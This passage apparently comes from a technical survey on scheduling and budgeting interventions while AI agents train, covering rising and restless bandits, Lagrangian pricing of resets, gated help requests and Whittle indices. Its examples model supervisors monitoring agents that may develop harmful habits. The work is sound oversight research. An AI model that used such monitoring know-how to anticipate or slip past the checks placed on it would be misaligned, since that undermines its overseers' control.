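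Waiting reduces the risk of each update. In their mathematical model, performance rises by $\mu$ per period on average, with random ups and downs of typical size $\sigma$. The probability that a version $h$ periods newer is worse is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu\sqrt{h}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu$ is half of $\sigma$, a version one period newer is worse 31 percent of the time. After four periods the figure is 16 percent, and after sixteen it is 2.3 percent. The noise here is in the versions themselves, so it accumulates while the organisation waits. That is why the ratio of gain to noise grows only with the square root of the waiting time. With the noisy tests at the start of this section, the error stayed at 7 points and the ratio grew in proportion to the wait.

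The ratio $\mu/\sigma$ is the *signal-to-noise ratio* of the improvement, and it determines most of the schedule. For a long run, Zhou and colleagues find that the best waiting time between updates is approximately

$$h \approx \frac{2\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\,\log\frac{T}{\epsilon}$$

Doubling the signal-to-noise ratio cuts the wait to a quarter. The safety budget $\epsilon$ appears only inside the logarithm, so each tenfold reduction in $\epsilon$ adds the same number of periods to the wait. If learning speeds up or slows down during the run, the waits change too, and the schedule allows more risk per update when progress is noisier.

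The formula is a poor guide to the actual number of periods. With 512 periods, a budget of 0.35 and $\mu$ at half of $\sigma$, it gives a wait of 58, but direct calculation with the probabilities above shows that evenly spaced updates meet the budget at intervals of 20. The full result includes a correction that shortens the wait and a term of unknown size, both of which are large at this scale. Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.98 or more between the formulas and the schedules their algorithm found, but a correlation would be just as high if one quantity were always three times the other. Direct calculation does support the logarithmic pattern. The shortest safe interval goes from 20 periods to 33 when the budget is ten times stricter, and to 47 when it is a hundred times stricter.

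The researchers compared their schedules with three simpler ones: updating at a fixed interval, splitting the risk equally between updates, and taking the first version whose risk falls below a set level. In simulated learning with a high signal-to-noise ratio and a budget of 0.01, their schedule captured 82 percent of the gain from updating at every opportunity, and the best fixed interval captured 53 percent. Splitting the risk equally was never more than 6 percentage points behind in any setting. Their method could not have scored worse than the simpler schedules, because its search includes all of them and the researchers used the same estimates to choose the schedules and to score them. The size of the gaps is still informative, but they would probably be smaller on new data.

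The clinical experiment uses the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned aspirin to patients after a stroke. The model learns which patients should receive aspirin, and its performance is the estimated share of patients alive and independent six months later. Zhou and colleagues drew 500 random training streams from 15,428 patient records. They refitted the model in each stream at 46 checkpoints, starting with 4,000 records and adding 250 each time, and scored every version on 3,857 other patients.

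The researchers estimated that updating at every checkpoint would have made the model worse in 22.5 of 45 cases. The schedule included no updates until the budget reached 0.43, which means accepting a bad update in nearly half of all runs. With data this noisy, careful timing can do little, and most of the safety comes from not updating the model. Some of the apparent deterioration may be error in the scores, since a few thousand patients is a small sample for detecting small differences between treatment rules. The researchers also shuffled the patients, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the kind of patient changes over time.

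Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their budget counts all bad updates equally, so a slight dip uses as much of it as a disaster. Their risk estimates can also be too low, in which case a schedule that appears to meet the budget can exceed it.

The larger difficulty for a supervisor of training is that these schedules are assumed not to affect later versions of the agent. That is reasonable when an organisation trains in the background and only chooses what to release. But a supervisor that resets the agent or changes its safeguard alters everything the agent learns afterwards, so the record of earlier runs would have to include runs with the same interventions at the same times. A supervisor in the middle of a run can also test the new version and keep the old one if the result is poor, which these schedules rule out.

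## What if an intervention pays off only after repeated use?

Some interventions improve with repeated use. The Blocker in Saunders and colleagues' work could not replace the researcher until it had learned from about 120 examples of catastrophic moves. A supervisor that judges such an intervention by its first few uses may abandon it just before it becomes useful.

In a *rising bandit*, an arm's expected payoff grows each time the supervisor uses it. Heidari, Kearns and Roth studied a noise-free version in 2016, and *Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its present name. In the 2020 paper, each arm was a machine-learning algorithm, each use was one more attempt at tuning it, and the payoff was the best accuracy so far, which can't fall. In these models, payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An arm that changes only when the supervisor uses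 it is called *rested*.

### How the length of the run changes the choice

Suppose intervention A yields a reward of 0.5 in every block. Intervention B yields 0.1 the first time it is used, 0.2 the second time, and so on, until its reward reaches 1 and stays there.

| Blocks in the run | A throughout | B throughout | One trial of each, then A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
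| 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 9.6 |

One trial of each gives a payoff of 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, so a supervisor that relies on single trials picks A however long the run is. Ordinary bandit methods correct this mistake slowly. For example, a supervisor might give the newest payoff a weight of 0.1 and choose at random one time in ten, as in the Online algorithm of Matiisen and colleagues. After one trial of each arm, it needs ten more trials of B before its estimate for B passes 0.5. It tries B in only one block in twenty, so the switch takes about 200 blocks.

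The supervisor also has to start B early. If it uses A for the first two blocks of a ten-block run, the remaining eight are worth 4.0 with A and only 3.6 with B.

An arm whose payoff rises with use has its highest average payoff when it gets every block. Splitting the run among such arms therefore never beats giving all of it to the one with the highest full-run average. For this reason, *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) measures regret against the best single arm. To identify that arm in advance, the supervisor would need to know every payoff curve to the end.

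### Why no rule works without a further assumption

In an example run of 120 blocks, one intervention always yields 0.5. The other yields nothing for its first 40 uses, then either yields 1 every time or continues to yield nothing. The supervisor cannot tell which until it has used this second intervention 40 times.

If the second intervention improves, using it throughout earns 80, while the steady one earns 60, so a supervisor that gives up before the 40th use loses at least 20. If it never improves, a supervisor that persists for 40 uses also loses 20, because the steady one would have earned 0.5 in each of those blocks. Tossing a coin at the start to decide whether to persist reduces the expected loss to 10 in both cases, a twelfth of the number of blocks. Metelli and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss in both cases. If the run and the wait are both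 ten times as long, the loss is also ten times as large, so the average loss per block does not shrink.

Limiting how much a payoff can change from one use to the next only scales the loss down. Metelli and colleagues note that such a limit is enough when payoffs fall with use. In that case, the supervisor sees an arm getting worse and can stop using it. When payoffs rise with use, the supervisor has to use an arm while its payoff is still low to discover that it will improve.

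The usual extra assumption is *diminishing returns*, or concavity: each use adds no more to the payoff than the use before. The last two payoffs then limit all later ones. If an arm has paid $\mu(n-1)$ and $\mu(n)$ on its latest two uses, its payoff on a later use $m$ satisfies

$$\mu(m) \le \mu(n) + (m-n)\,\big[\mu(n) - \mu(n-1)\big]$$

With diminishing returns, an arm whose payoff is zero on its first two uses will never have a positive payoff, so two uses are enough to distinguish the two cases above. If B's payoff had been 0.1 and then 0.12, it could be at most 0.28 on the tenth use, and the supervisor could safely choose A. Li and colleagues drop an arm once the upper limit on its payoff at the end of the run is no higher than another arm's current payoff. They measure the slope over several recent uses instead of one, because real tuning curves have diminishing returns only approximately.

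Even with diminishing returns, the problem is hard when there are many arms. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, proves that with $k$ arms, no algorithm can guarantee more than a share of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the best possible reward. In the hard cases, most arms level off after $T/\sqrt{k}$ uses, where $T$ is the number of rounds, and one keeps rising. With 100 arms and 1,000 blocks, the good arm looks like the others for its first 100 uses. The supervisor can use only ten arms that many times, so its chance of finding the good one is about one in ten. A simple randomised algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of the $1/\sqrt{k}$ limit.

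A supervisor with records of similar problems can do better by using them to learn when to give up on an arm. Ravichandran's rule drops an arm once its payoff falls below a reference curve, and one parameter sets how sharply the curve bends. She proves that a moderate number of past problems is enough to tune this parameter. In tests on recorded learning curves from 27 datasets, with 22 arms each, the parameter's value made little difference on most datasets and a clear difference on a few.

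### Extrapolating the recent slope

Metelli and colleagues turn the upper limit into a rule for choosing arms, called R-ed-UCB. In block $t$, the supervisor computes for each arm $i$, which it has used $N_i$ times so far,

$$\bar\mu_i(t) = \mu_i(N_i) + (t - N_i)\,\big[\mu_i(N_i) - \mu_i(N_i-1)\big]$$

and uses the arm with the largest result. This is the most that the arm could be paying by now if the supervisor had used it in every block. The rule is optimistic because, with diminishing returns, the estimate is never below the true value.

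In the example, the supervisor first uses A and B twice each. In block 5, A's estimate is 0.5 because its slope is zero, and B's is 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the supervisor breaks the tie in favour of B, it stays with B, since B's estimate grows by 0.1 per block. Over twenty blocks it earns 14.5, one point less than the best possible. Over ten blocks it earns only 4.6, less than A alone would have earned, because the four opening trials take up so much of the run. Over eight blocks it earns 3.1 and ends up with the wrong arm. R-ed-UCB extrapolates to the current block, not to the end of the run, so it doesn't require the run's length, but it cannot avoid an arm that has too little time left to pay off.

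Extrapolating from an estimated slope magnifies noise. Suppose the supervisor has used an arm ten times, and the payoff is learning progress measured on 100 test episodes, with an error of about 7 points. If these errors are independent, the average of the latest five payoffs has an error of about 3 points. To estimate the slope, the supervisor subtracts the average of the previous five payoffs and divides by five, which gives an error of about 0.9 points per block. Extrapolating from ten uses to block 100 multiplies the slope by 90, and its error grows to about 80 points. With 40 uses and averages over 20 payoffs, the extrapolated error is still about 7 points.

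R-ed-UCB therefore adds a margin for error to each estimate:

$$\sigma\,(t - N_i + h - 1)\sqrt{\frac{10\log(1/\delta)}{h^3}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in one payoff, $h$ is the window, and $\delta$ sets how rarely the true error may exceed the margin. The error in an ordinary average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{h}$, but this margin has $h^{3/2}$ in the denominator and grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Rarely used arms have large margins, so the supervisor has to keep returning to them. A wider window reduces noise but includes older, steeper parts of the curve, which makes the estimate too high.

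One part of the regret bound depends on how quickly the payoffs level off. The other comes from noise and grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, so even when payoffs level off quickly, a run has to be about eight times as long to halve the average loss per round.

### Choosing an intervention by a deadline

Sometimes a supervisor cares little about the payoffs along the way and wants to know which intervention will be best after enough use. For instance, it might develop several safeguards on test agents in order to recommend one for later runs. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro et al., 2024) studies this problem with a fixed number of rounds $T$, and defines the best arm as the one with the highest expected payoff on its $T$-th use. By that standard, B is already better than A in an eight-block run, because its payoff on the eighth use is 0.8,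 although A has the higher total payoff.

They propose two methods, R-UCBE and R-SR. R-UCBE uses each arm's slope to extrapolate its payoff to round $T$, adds a margin for error, and uses the arm with the highest result. R-SR assumes that each arm's payoff will stay at its recent average. It uses all remaining arms equally often, drops the one with the lowest recent average, and repeats until one is left. With five arms and 1,000 rounds, it drops an arm when each remaining arm has had 112, 140, 186 and 279 uses. The recommended arm has had only 279 uses, so the supervisor has not seen its later payoffs.

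Both methods need a minimum number of rounds, and Mussi and colleagues prove that every algorithm does, even without noise. In their hard cases, a supervisor with too few rounds does no better than guessing at random. For example, the formula requires 10,000 rounds for 65 arms whose gains per use shrink as $n^{-1.5}$, when 64 of them trail the best by 0.01 at the deadline.

In a test with five simulated arms, one arm was best for deadlines up to 185 rounds and another for later ones. Every method tested chose the wrong arm more than 20 percent of the time for deadlines before that point. R-UCBE became reliable at slightly longer deadlines, while R-SR needed more than 1,000 rounds to bring its errors below 5 percent. But R-UCBE had spent so many rounds on the other arms that its recommended arm was still underdeveloped, and R-SR's recommended arm gave a higher reward at the deadline.

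### Doing without diminishing returns

Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2025) drop the assumption in *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* and study how long it takes for the best arm to look better than the others. *Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution for each arm's payoff, draws one value from each distribution, and uses the arm with the highest draw. It usually picks the arm that looks best, but an arm with few trials has a wide distribution, so it still gets picked occasionally.

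They measure difficulty by how many times the best arm must be used before its average payoff so far exceeds every other arm's full-run average. For B this takes ten uses, when its average reaches 0.55 against 0.5 for A. Ten uses take up all of a ten-block run but only a tenth of a 100-block run. Fiandri and colleagues first use every arm at least as many times as this measure requires, then switch to Thompson sampling. From then on, the problem is about as hard as an ordinary bandit. They also prove that any algorithm's worst-case regret grows in proportion to this measure, even without noise.

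This is consistent with the impossibility result. In the 120-block example, the late-improving arm needs 81 uses before its average passes 0.5, and this number grows with the length of the run. The supervisor also has to guess the number in advance to know how long to keep trying each arm.

In simulations, the specialised rules helped mainly when the best arm took a long time to emerge. Metelli and colleagues compared R-ed-UCB with several other bandit methods on 15 simulated arms over 200,000 rounds, and it came second to a form of Thompson sampling that uses only recent payoffs. In a two-arm problem where the better arm emerged only after a long period of use, R-ed-UCB beat all the other methods over the full run. It also beat the comparison methods at choosing among seven classifiers that learned to label film reviews, one review per use. When Fiandri and colleagues repeated the film-review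 test over 50,000 rounds, ordinary Thompson sampling did better than R-ed-UCB.

In the simulation with 15 arms, the versions of Thompson sampling that first tried each arm 2,000 times used 30,000 of their 100,000 rounds to do so. They caught up with R-ed-UCB only after about 50,000 rounds.

### When all the interventions act on the same agent

In the frozen lake, which has three safeguards, R-ed-UCB would use six of the eleven blocks to try each safeguard twice before it first chose between them. Diminishing returns are also doubtful there, because an agent's success rate can stay at zero until it first reaches the goal and then rise quickly. A supervisor that relied on diminishing returns would rule out any safeguard that scored zero in its first two blocks.

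The larger problem is that these models treat the arms as independent. B's payoff depends only on how often the supervisor has used B, so five blocks of A and five of B earn 4.0 in any order. The best policy under these models uses a single arm throughout. But on the frozen lake the order mattered, because the hard reset was useful only after a soft one had taught the agent to cross. Metelli and colleagues list the case where all arms act on a shared set of parameters as future work, and this case includes training a single agent.

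In *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering*, Genalti, Mussi and colleagues (2024) link arms in a network, so that using an arm advances its own payoff and the payoffs of all arms linked to it. If A and B are linked, B improves while the supervisor uses A. The supervisor can use A for five blocks, earning 2.5, and then B for five blocks, earning 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The total is 6.5, compared with 5.5 for using B for all ten blocks. Using B first and then A earns only 4.0.

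When the arms form separate groups and every arm in a group is linked to every other, the best policy is to pick the best group and always use its arm with the highest current reward. With other patterns of links, finding the best policy is NP-hard even for a supervisor that knows every reward curve, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. The best policy may then be neither to keep using one arm nor to always use the arm with the highest current reward, and Genalti and colleagues consider the problem closer to an MDP than to an ordinary bandit. A supervisor can still use the extrapolation method without knowing the links, and its regret grows more slowly than the length of the run if rewards level off fast enough.

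This model still cannot describe the frozen lake. Its links work in both directions, but in the frozen lake soft resets prepared agents for hard ones and not the reverse. Every arm in the model also improves with its own use, but the hard reset did not. Because links are either present or absent, the model cannot represent an intervention that helps a second one a little and a third a lot. The rising version also excludes interventions that make later ones less effective, such as a gentle safeguard that teaches an agent to rely on rescues. Genalti and colleagues treat falling payoffs separately and prove that this version of the problem cannot be learned when the links are arbitrary.

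A model for safety training would need the strength and sign of each intervention's effect on itself and on every other intervention. That takes nine numbers for three interventions and a hundred for ten, but training an agent for eleven blocks yields only eleven noisy payoffs.

Modelling the agent's state may take fewer numbers. Suppose an agent either can or cannot cross the lake. For each safeguard, the supervisor needs the probability that a block under it teaches a beginner to cross and the probability that a competent agent loses the skill, which makes six numbers for three safeguards and twenty for ten. This model would also explain why the hard reset fails, since a block under it has almost no chance of teaching a beginner to cross. The supervisor would again have a small POMDP, in which the value of each intervention depends on the supervisor's belief about the agent, not on a count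 of past uses.

Before building any such model, a supervisor with several agents can check whether order matters by training some agents with A and then B, and others with B and then A, for the same number of blocks each. If final scores vary by about 10 points between agents trained the same way, the supervisor needs about 16 agents in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect of order.

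## How should a limited budget of interventions be spent?

A supervisor limited to ten resets should use one now only if it would not do more good later or on another agent. Working this out exactly requires planning the whole run in advance. The usual shortcut replaces the budget with a penalty for each reset and adjusts the penalty until the number of resets fits the budget.

### From a budget to a price

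Let $V(S)$ be the average final score of agents trained under schedule $S$, $C(S)$ the average number of interventions the schedule uses, and $B$ the budget. Instead of maximising $V$ subject to $C \le B$, the supervisor maximises

$$V(S) - \lambda\,\big(C(S) - B\big)$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the price of one intervention, in points of score. The supervisor starts with a guess and corrects it after each period, in which it has used $c$ interventions against a budget of $B$ for that period:

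$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - B)\big)$$

Like the penalty in a constrained MDP, the price rises after overspending and falls after underspending. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast it changes.

The supervisor that suspected a harmful habit intervened when its belief exceeded 1/3.6, or 0.278. Adding a price of 0.8 to the intervention's cost of 1 raises this threshold to 1.8/3.6, or 0.5. Suppose the supervisor watches many agents and has a budget of ten interventions per block but uses fourteen. With a step size of 0.1, the price rises to 1.2 and the threshold to 0.61. If it then uses only seven, the price falls to 0.9 and the threshold to 0.53.

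A schedule that underspends gets a bonus in the priced formula and never a penalty. The best priced score is therefore at least as high as the best score within the budget, whatever the price. Meshram and Kaza (2025), in *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits*, prove this for a supervisor of many agents with hidden states, and look for the price that brings the two scores closest together. (The update formula printed in their paper has the opposite sign from the one above and would lower the price after overspending.)

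A penalty on each intervention keeps use within the budget only on average. A supervisor with exactly ten resets for a single run also needs a hard limit, and may then have none left when it most needs one. Beginners need more interventions than competent agents, so a target that spreads the budget evenly across blocks of training would raise the penalty just when interventions help most. Records of earlier agents can help set more realistic targets for each block.

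### What a price does to a learned schedule

CISR does not penalize rescues during training. To add a penalty, the supervisor would subtract $\lambda$ times the number of rescues from each agent's final score before passing that score to the search. Turchetta and colleagues did not try this, and the numbers in this example are invented.

An agent on the frozen lake trains for eleven blocks, starting under a soft reset and later switching to a hard one. It needs the fewest rescues when it switches at an intermediate point, because switching earlier or later leads to more close calls.

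| Blocks under the soft reset | Success rate (%) | Rescues | Net score at a price of 0.3 | Net score at a price of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 50 | 65.0 | 30 |
| 4 | 90 | 44 | 76.8 | 46 |
| 5 | 94 | 50 | 79.0 | 44 |
| 6 | 96 | 60 | 78.0 | 36 |
| 7 | 95 | 70 | 74.0 | 25 |

If schedules are not penalized for rescues, the best time to switch is after six blocks. With a penalty of 0.3 points per rescue, it is after five, and with a penalty of 1 point, after four. Switching after three blocks is not best at any penalty, because it uses more rescues than switching after four and produces a worse agent. In CISR's terms, the penalty lowers the return an agent must reach before it moves on.

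The best time to switch can also be later. If a person has to carry a robot back to the start after every hard reset but only nudge it after a soft one, hard resets should be given more weight. The switch should then wait until the agent rarely triggers them.

Some budgets can't be spent exactly at any price. With a budget of 55 rescues, for example, any price above 0.2 selects five blocks (50 rescues) or fewer, and any price below 0.2 selects six (60 rescues). A supervisor of many agents can use five blocks for half of them and six for the rest, which meets the budget on average. If there is only one agent, the supervisor has to settle for five blocks.

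Penalizing rescues also makes the search noisier. Suppose the standard deviation among identically trained agents is about 3 points for final score and, independently, 10 for number of rescues. The standard deviation of the net score is then about 4 points if each rescue subtracts 0.3 points, and more than 10 if each subtracts 1. With the larger penalty, the search needs about twelve times as many agents to be as precise as a search that ignores rescues.

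### One agent and many moments

With one agent in training and one person on call, the supervisor has to choose which moments deserve the person's attention. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the person set a target rate of requests for help, and the program decides when to make them. The agent learns by imitating a person who steers the robot remotely. It hands over control when it needs help, and it retrains after every episode on everything the person has done so far.

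The agent asks for help when either of two measures is too high:

- *Novelty* shows whether the agent is in unfamiliar territory. The researchers train several copies of the policy on different random samples of the person's data, and novelty is the amount by which the copies' proposed actions differ.
- *Risk* is one minus the estimated chance of reaching the goal from the current position, with later success counting for less. A second network learns this estimate. It can flag a familiar but delicate moment, such as lowering a ring over a peg, that the novelty measure would miss.

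To keep requests for help near a target of 1 percent, the program sets each threshold so that 1 percent of the states the agent has visited so far exceed it. After 5,000 states, the thresholds are the 50th-highest novelty and the 50th-highest risk. Once the agent asks for help, the person stays in control until the agent's proposed actions are close to their own and the risk is below its median. This condition is stricter than the one for asking, so control doesn't flip back and forth.

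If two gates each let an agent request help 1 percent of the time, the total can reach 2 percent. In a simulated peg task, the agent asked for help because of novelty at a rate of 1.15 percent and because of risk at 0.79 percent. Hoque and colleagues describe both rates as approximately within the budget, but their sum of 1.94 percent is nearly twice the 1 percent target. A supervisor with a strict limit on total interventions should divide it between the gates.

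The target also limits the number of requests and not the time they take. Hoque and colleagues define the person's burden as

$$\text{burden} = \text{requests} \times (\text{time to switch} + \text{actions per request})$$

On the peg task, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 requests for help and 43.6 human actions per successful training episode. LazyDAgger, an earlier method that asks for help when it predicts a large gap between its own action and the person's, averaged 1.46 requests but only 13.2 human actions. If the burden on the person is the number of human actions plus the time spent switching, ThriftyDAgger's is lower only when each switch takes as long as more than about 52 actions, or roughly half of a typical successful episode.

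The extra help produced a better agent. After training, ThriftyDAgger's agent succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger's and 57 for an agent trained by a person who watched constantly and chose when to step in. More human data cannot be the whole explanation, because a version without the novelty gate used 35.1 human actions per episode and succeeded only 49 times.

In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots on this task. Between requests they played a card-matching game, which stood in for work that needs concentration.

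| Method | Requests or interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger (older, same kind of gate) | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| Person watches and decides | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | did not play |

People who chose when to intervene did so more often than ThriftyDAgger asked them to, and the robots completed fewer tasks. They probably noticed problems late because they had three robots to watch. Each session lasted only 350 time steps, so the study doesn't show how people cope over a working day.

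The risk measure covers task failure, which is different from harm. A robot that reliably reaches the goal but knocks over a glass on the way has low risk by this definition. To guide a safety budget, the network would have to learn the chance of reaching the goal without an accident, which requires examples of accidents or close calls.

### Gates that learn when help is useful

If the program keeps recomputing the thresholds to meet a fixed target of 1 percent, the agent will go on asking for help about 1 percent of the time even after it has mastered the task. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, also found that disagreement between copies of a policy was a poor indicator of danger. In one simulated drive, it didn't trigger a request for help when a car suddenly turned in front of the agent, but later triggered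 one on a curve that the agent could handle.

Their gate learns from the expert's interventions. A network scores the expert's action −1 and the agent's action in the same state +1, if the two differ by more than a tolerance. As the agent comes to match the expert, fewer of its actions get a +1 and the scores fall. A second training rule passes high scores back to earlier states, so the agent can request help before it makes the mistake. Removing this rule cut the success rate in the driving task from 82 to 57 percent.

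Every method could use at most 2,000 expert steps. In the driving task, Cai and colleagues' agent succeeded on 82 percent of test routes and ThriftyDAgger's on 58 percent. The expert was in control for a similar share of training, 24 percent and 21 percent respectively, so the advantage came mostly from when the expert intervened. In a small maze of rooms, Cai and colleagues' method used about 400 expert steps and its agent reached the goal 63 percent of the time, while ThriftyDAgger used all 2,000 and its agent reached the goal 42 percent of the time.

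Methods in which the expert watches and decides did worse, at 61 and 62 percent in the driving task, but the way the budget was counted put them at a disadvantage. The expert has to watch every step they train on, and each watched step uses up budget, so they got 2,000 steps of driving in total while Cai and colleagues' agent got 7,700. This comparison is fair only if watching is as tiring as steering. The experts were also neural networks standing in for people, and unlike people, they never get distracted and need no time to take over.

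Both gates test whether the agent needs help, while *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers whether the supervisor can provide it. The agent is a small language model that carries out tasks on simulated websites, one after another. When it fails, it can call a stronger model, GPT-4o, to demonstrate the task, and then train on the demonstration and its own failed attempt. GPT-4o solved only 84 of the 125 tasks in one set and 73 of 150 in the other, so many calls would be wasted.

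The gate keeps a record of earlier calls and whether each one succeeded. For a new failure, it finds the most similar past tasks and estimates GPT-4o's chance of success as

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if GPT-4o solved past task $i$ and 0 if it did not, and $w_i$ is larger for more similar tasks. Suppose the three nearest tasks have weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and GPT-4o solved only the second. The estimate is 0.6/1.8, or 0.33. The threshold was 0.35 in the first set of tasks, where the gate would skip the call, and 0.30 in the second, where it would make it. If the record contains nothing similar enough, the gate makes the call anyway in order to learn.

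Zhang and colleagues combined the gate with a method that trains only on the most informative steps of each attempt. They tested the combination on both sets of tasks with two training algorithms, DPO and SimPO, and compared it with a version that called GPT-4o after every failure.

| Tasks and algorithm | Calls, always asking | Calls, with the gate | Solved first time, always asking | Solved first time, with the gate |
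|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, DPO | 87 | 65 | 37.5 | 40.5 |
| First set, SimPO | 76.5 | 63.5 | 44.5 | 40.5 |
| Second set, DPO | 105 | 76.5 | 41 | 39 |
| Second set, SimPO | 97.5 | 77 | 50 | 46 |

The gate reduced calls by 22.6 percent on average, but the agent solved fewer tasks in three of the four comparisons. With SimPO on the second set, the gate saved 20.5 calls and the agent solved 4 fewer tasks, so the gate is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than about five calls. With DPO on the same tasks, the threshold is about fourteen calls.

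The gate's estimates are also only moderately good. Zhang and colleagues replayed 111 failures, of which GPT-4o could solve 40. The gate found 35 of these with 85 calls, while the same number of random calls would have found 31. The only loss from its errors here was computing time. If a supervisor skips a hard case involving a dangerous agent, the agent remains dangerous, so the supervisor needs another response, such as pausing it.

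### Many agents and few interventions

A supervisor of several agents has to compare them by how likely it thinks each one is to have a harmful habit, how likely the intervention is to work, and how much the intervention costs. In this example, every agent with a harmful habit does one unit of harm, and the supervisor has three units of budget.

| Agent | Belief in harm | Chance the intervention works | Expected gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
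|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |

Treating the agent most likely to be harmful gains the least, because the intervention seldom works on it. Ranking agents by gain per unit of budget selects agent 3, then agent 1, for a total gain of 0.34, and leaves one unit, which is too little to treat agent 2. Treating only agent 2 uses the whole budget and gains 0.36.

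Setting a price per unit leads to the same mistake. At prices between 0.12 and 0.16, the supervisor treats agents 1 and 3 and uses two units. Below 0.12, it treats every agent and uses five. The priced problem gives an upper bound of 0.46, which corresponds to treating agents 1 and 3 and a third of agent 2.

The error shrinks as the number of agents grows. With a hundred agents of each kind and 300 units, ranking by gain per unit leads to treating all agents of kinds 1 and 3, for a gain of 34. The remaining 100 units are enough to treat 33 agents of kind 2, which adds 11.9. The total of 45.9 is close to the upper bound of 46, while treating only agents of kind 2 would gain 36.

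### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

Agents also change even when the supervisor leaves them alone, so the problem can be modeled as a *restless bandit*, a bandit whose arms keep changing while nobody uses them. Each agent is an arm, and in every round the supervisor can intervene on $k$ of the $N$ agents. An exact solution has to consider every combination of agents' states. Fifty agents with two states each have about $10^{15}$ combinations, and there are about ten billion ways to choose ten agents for intervention.

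Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988, which treats each agent separately:

1. Take one agent and imagine that the supervisor receives a payment $m$ in every round in which it leaves that agent alone.
2. Work out the best long-run policy for the agent at that payment.
3. Find the payment at which intervening now and leaving the agent alone are equally good. This is the agent's *Whittle index*.
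4. Do this for every agent, and intervene on the $k$ agents with the highest indices.

The payment is equivalent to the earlier price, because charging $\lambda$ for an intervention leads to the same choices as paying $\lambda$ for going without one. The index is the highest price at which intervening on this agent is still worthwhile.

The method requires a condition called *indexability*, which means that if the supervisor leaves an agent alone at one payment, it must also do so at any higher payment when its belief about the agent is the same. Otherwise the supervisor might leave an agent alone at a payment of 1, intervene at 2 and leave it alone again at 3, and no single number would describe the agent's priority. Even with indexability, the index rule is an approximation. Under some conditions it approaches the best policy as the number of agents grows and the share that the supervisor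 can treat stays fixed, but three agents are far from that limit.

*Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions* (Mate, Killian and colleagues, 2020) studies the case in which intervening also reveals the agent's state. The agents are tuberculosis patients who may not be taking their medicine, and a health worker can call only a few each day. A call shows whether the patient is taking it, so the uncertainty "collapses", then grows until the next call.

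The belief about each patient therefore depends only on what the last call revealed and how many days have passed since. For an AI agent, suppose that without an intervention a well-behaved agent stays well-behaved with probability 0.9 and a misbehaving one recovers with probability 0.1. Intervening raises these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.7. If the supervisor intervenes and finds misbehaviour, its belief that the agent will behave well is 0.70 for the next round, then 0.66, 0.63 and 0.60 for the following rounds if it leaves the agent alone. If it finds good behaviour, the sequence is 0.95, 0.86, 0.79 and 0.73. Over 180 rounds each agent has at most 360 possible beliefs, so a computer can calculate an index for each belief in advance.

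For a belief $b$ that the agent is behaving well, the supervisor compares the value of leaving it alone,

$$m + b + \beta\, V(b')$$

with the value of intervening,

$$b + \beta\,\big[\,b\,V(p_1) + (1-b)\,V(p_0)\,\big]$$

Here $b'$ is the belief one round later, $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the beliefs after an intervention finds good or bad behaviour (0.95 and 0.70 in the example), and $V$ is the value of continuing optimally. The discount factor $\beta$ is the weight of the next round relative to this one.

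The index accounts for how long the benefit of an intervention lasts, which a greedy rule ignores. Suppose one agent is misbehaving but will recover by the next round with probability 0.6, or 0.9 if the supervisor intervenes. Another is behaving well and will continue to do so with probability 0.78, or 0.98 with an intervention, but once it starts misbehaving it has only a 2 percent chance of recovering each round. A greedy supervisor chooses the first agent because intervening raises its chance of behaving well next round by 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the second.

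Without further interventions, each gain shrinks every round by a factor equal to the probability of staying good minus the probability of recovering. If the first agent stays good with probability 0.9, its factor is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the intervention adds 0.3/(1 − 0.3) = 0.43 rounds of good behaviour. The second agent's factor is 0.76, so intervening on it adds 0.2/(1 − 0.76) = 0.83 rounds. Intervening on the second, more fragile agent is therefore almost twice as effective.

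In a simulation that Mate and colleagues built from such cases, the greedy rule did worse than choosing patients at random. In a simulation based on real records of tuberculosis treatment, their index rule did nearly as well as a planner who could see every patient's state. For 200 patients, the index rule took 3 seconds, while an earlier general method took 3,708 seconds and gave almost the same results. The records did not show which patients had received calls, so they had to assume how much a call helps.

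### More states and more kinds of intervention

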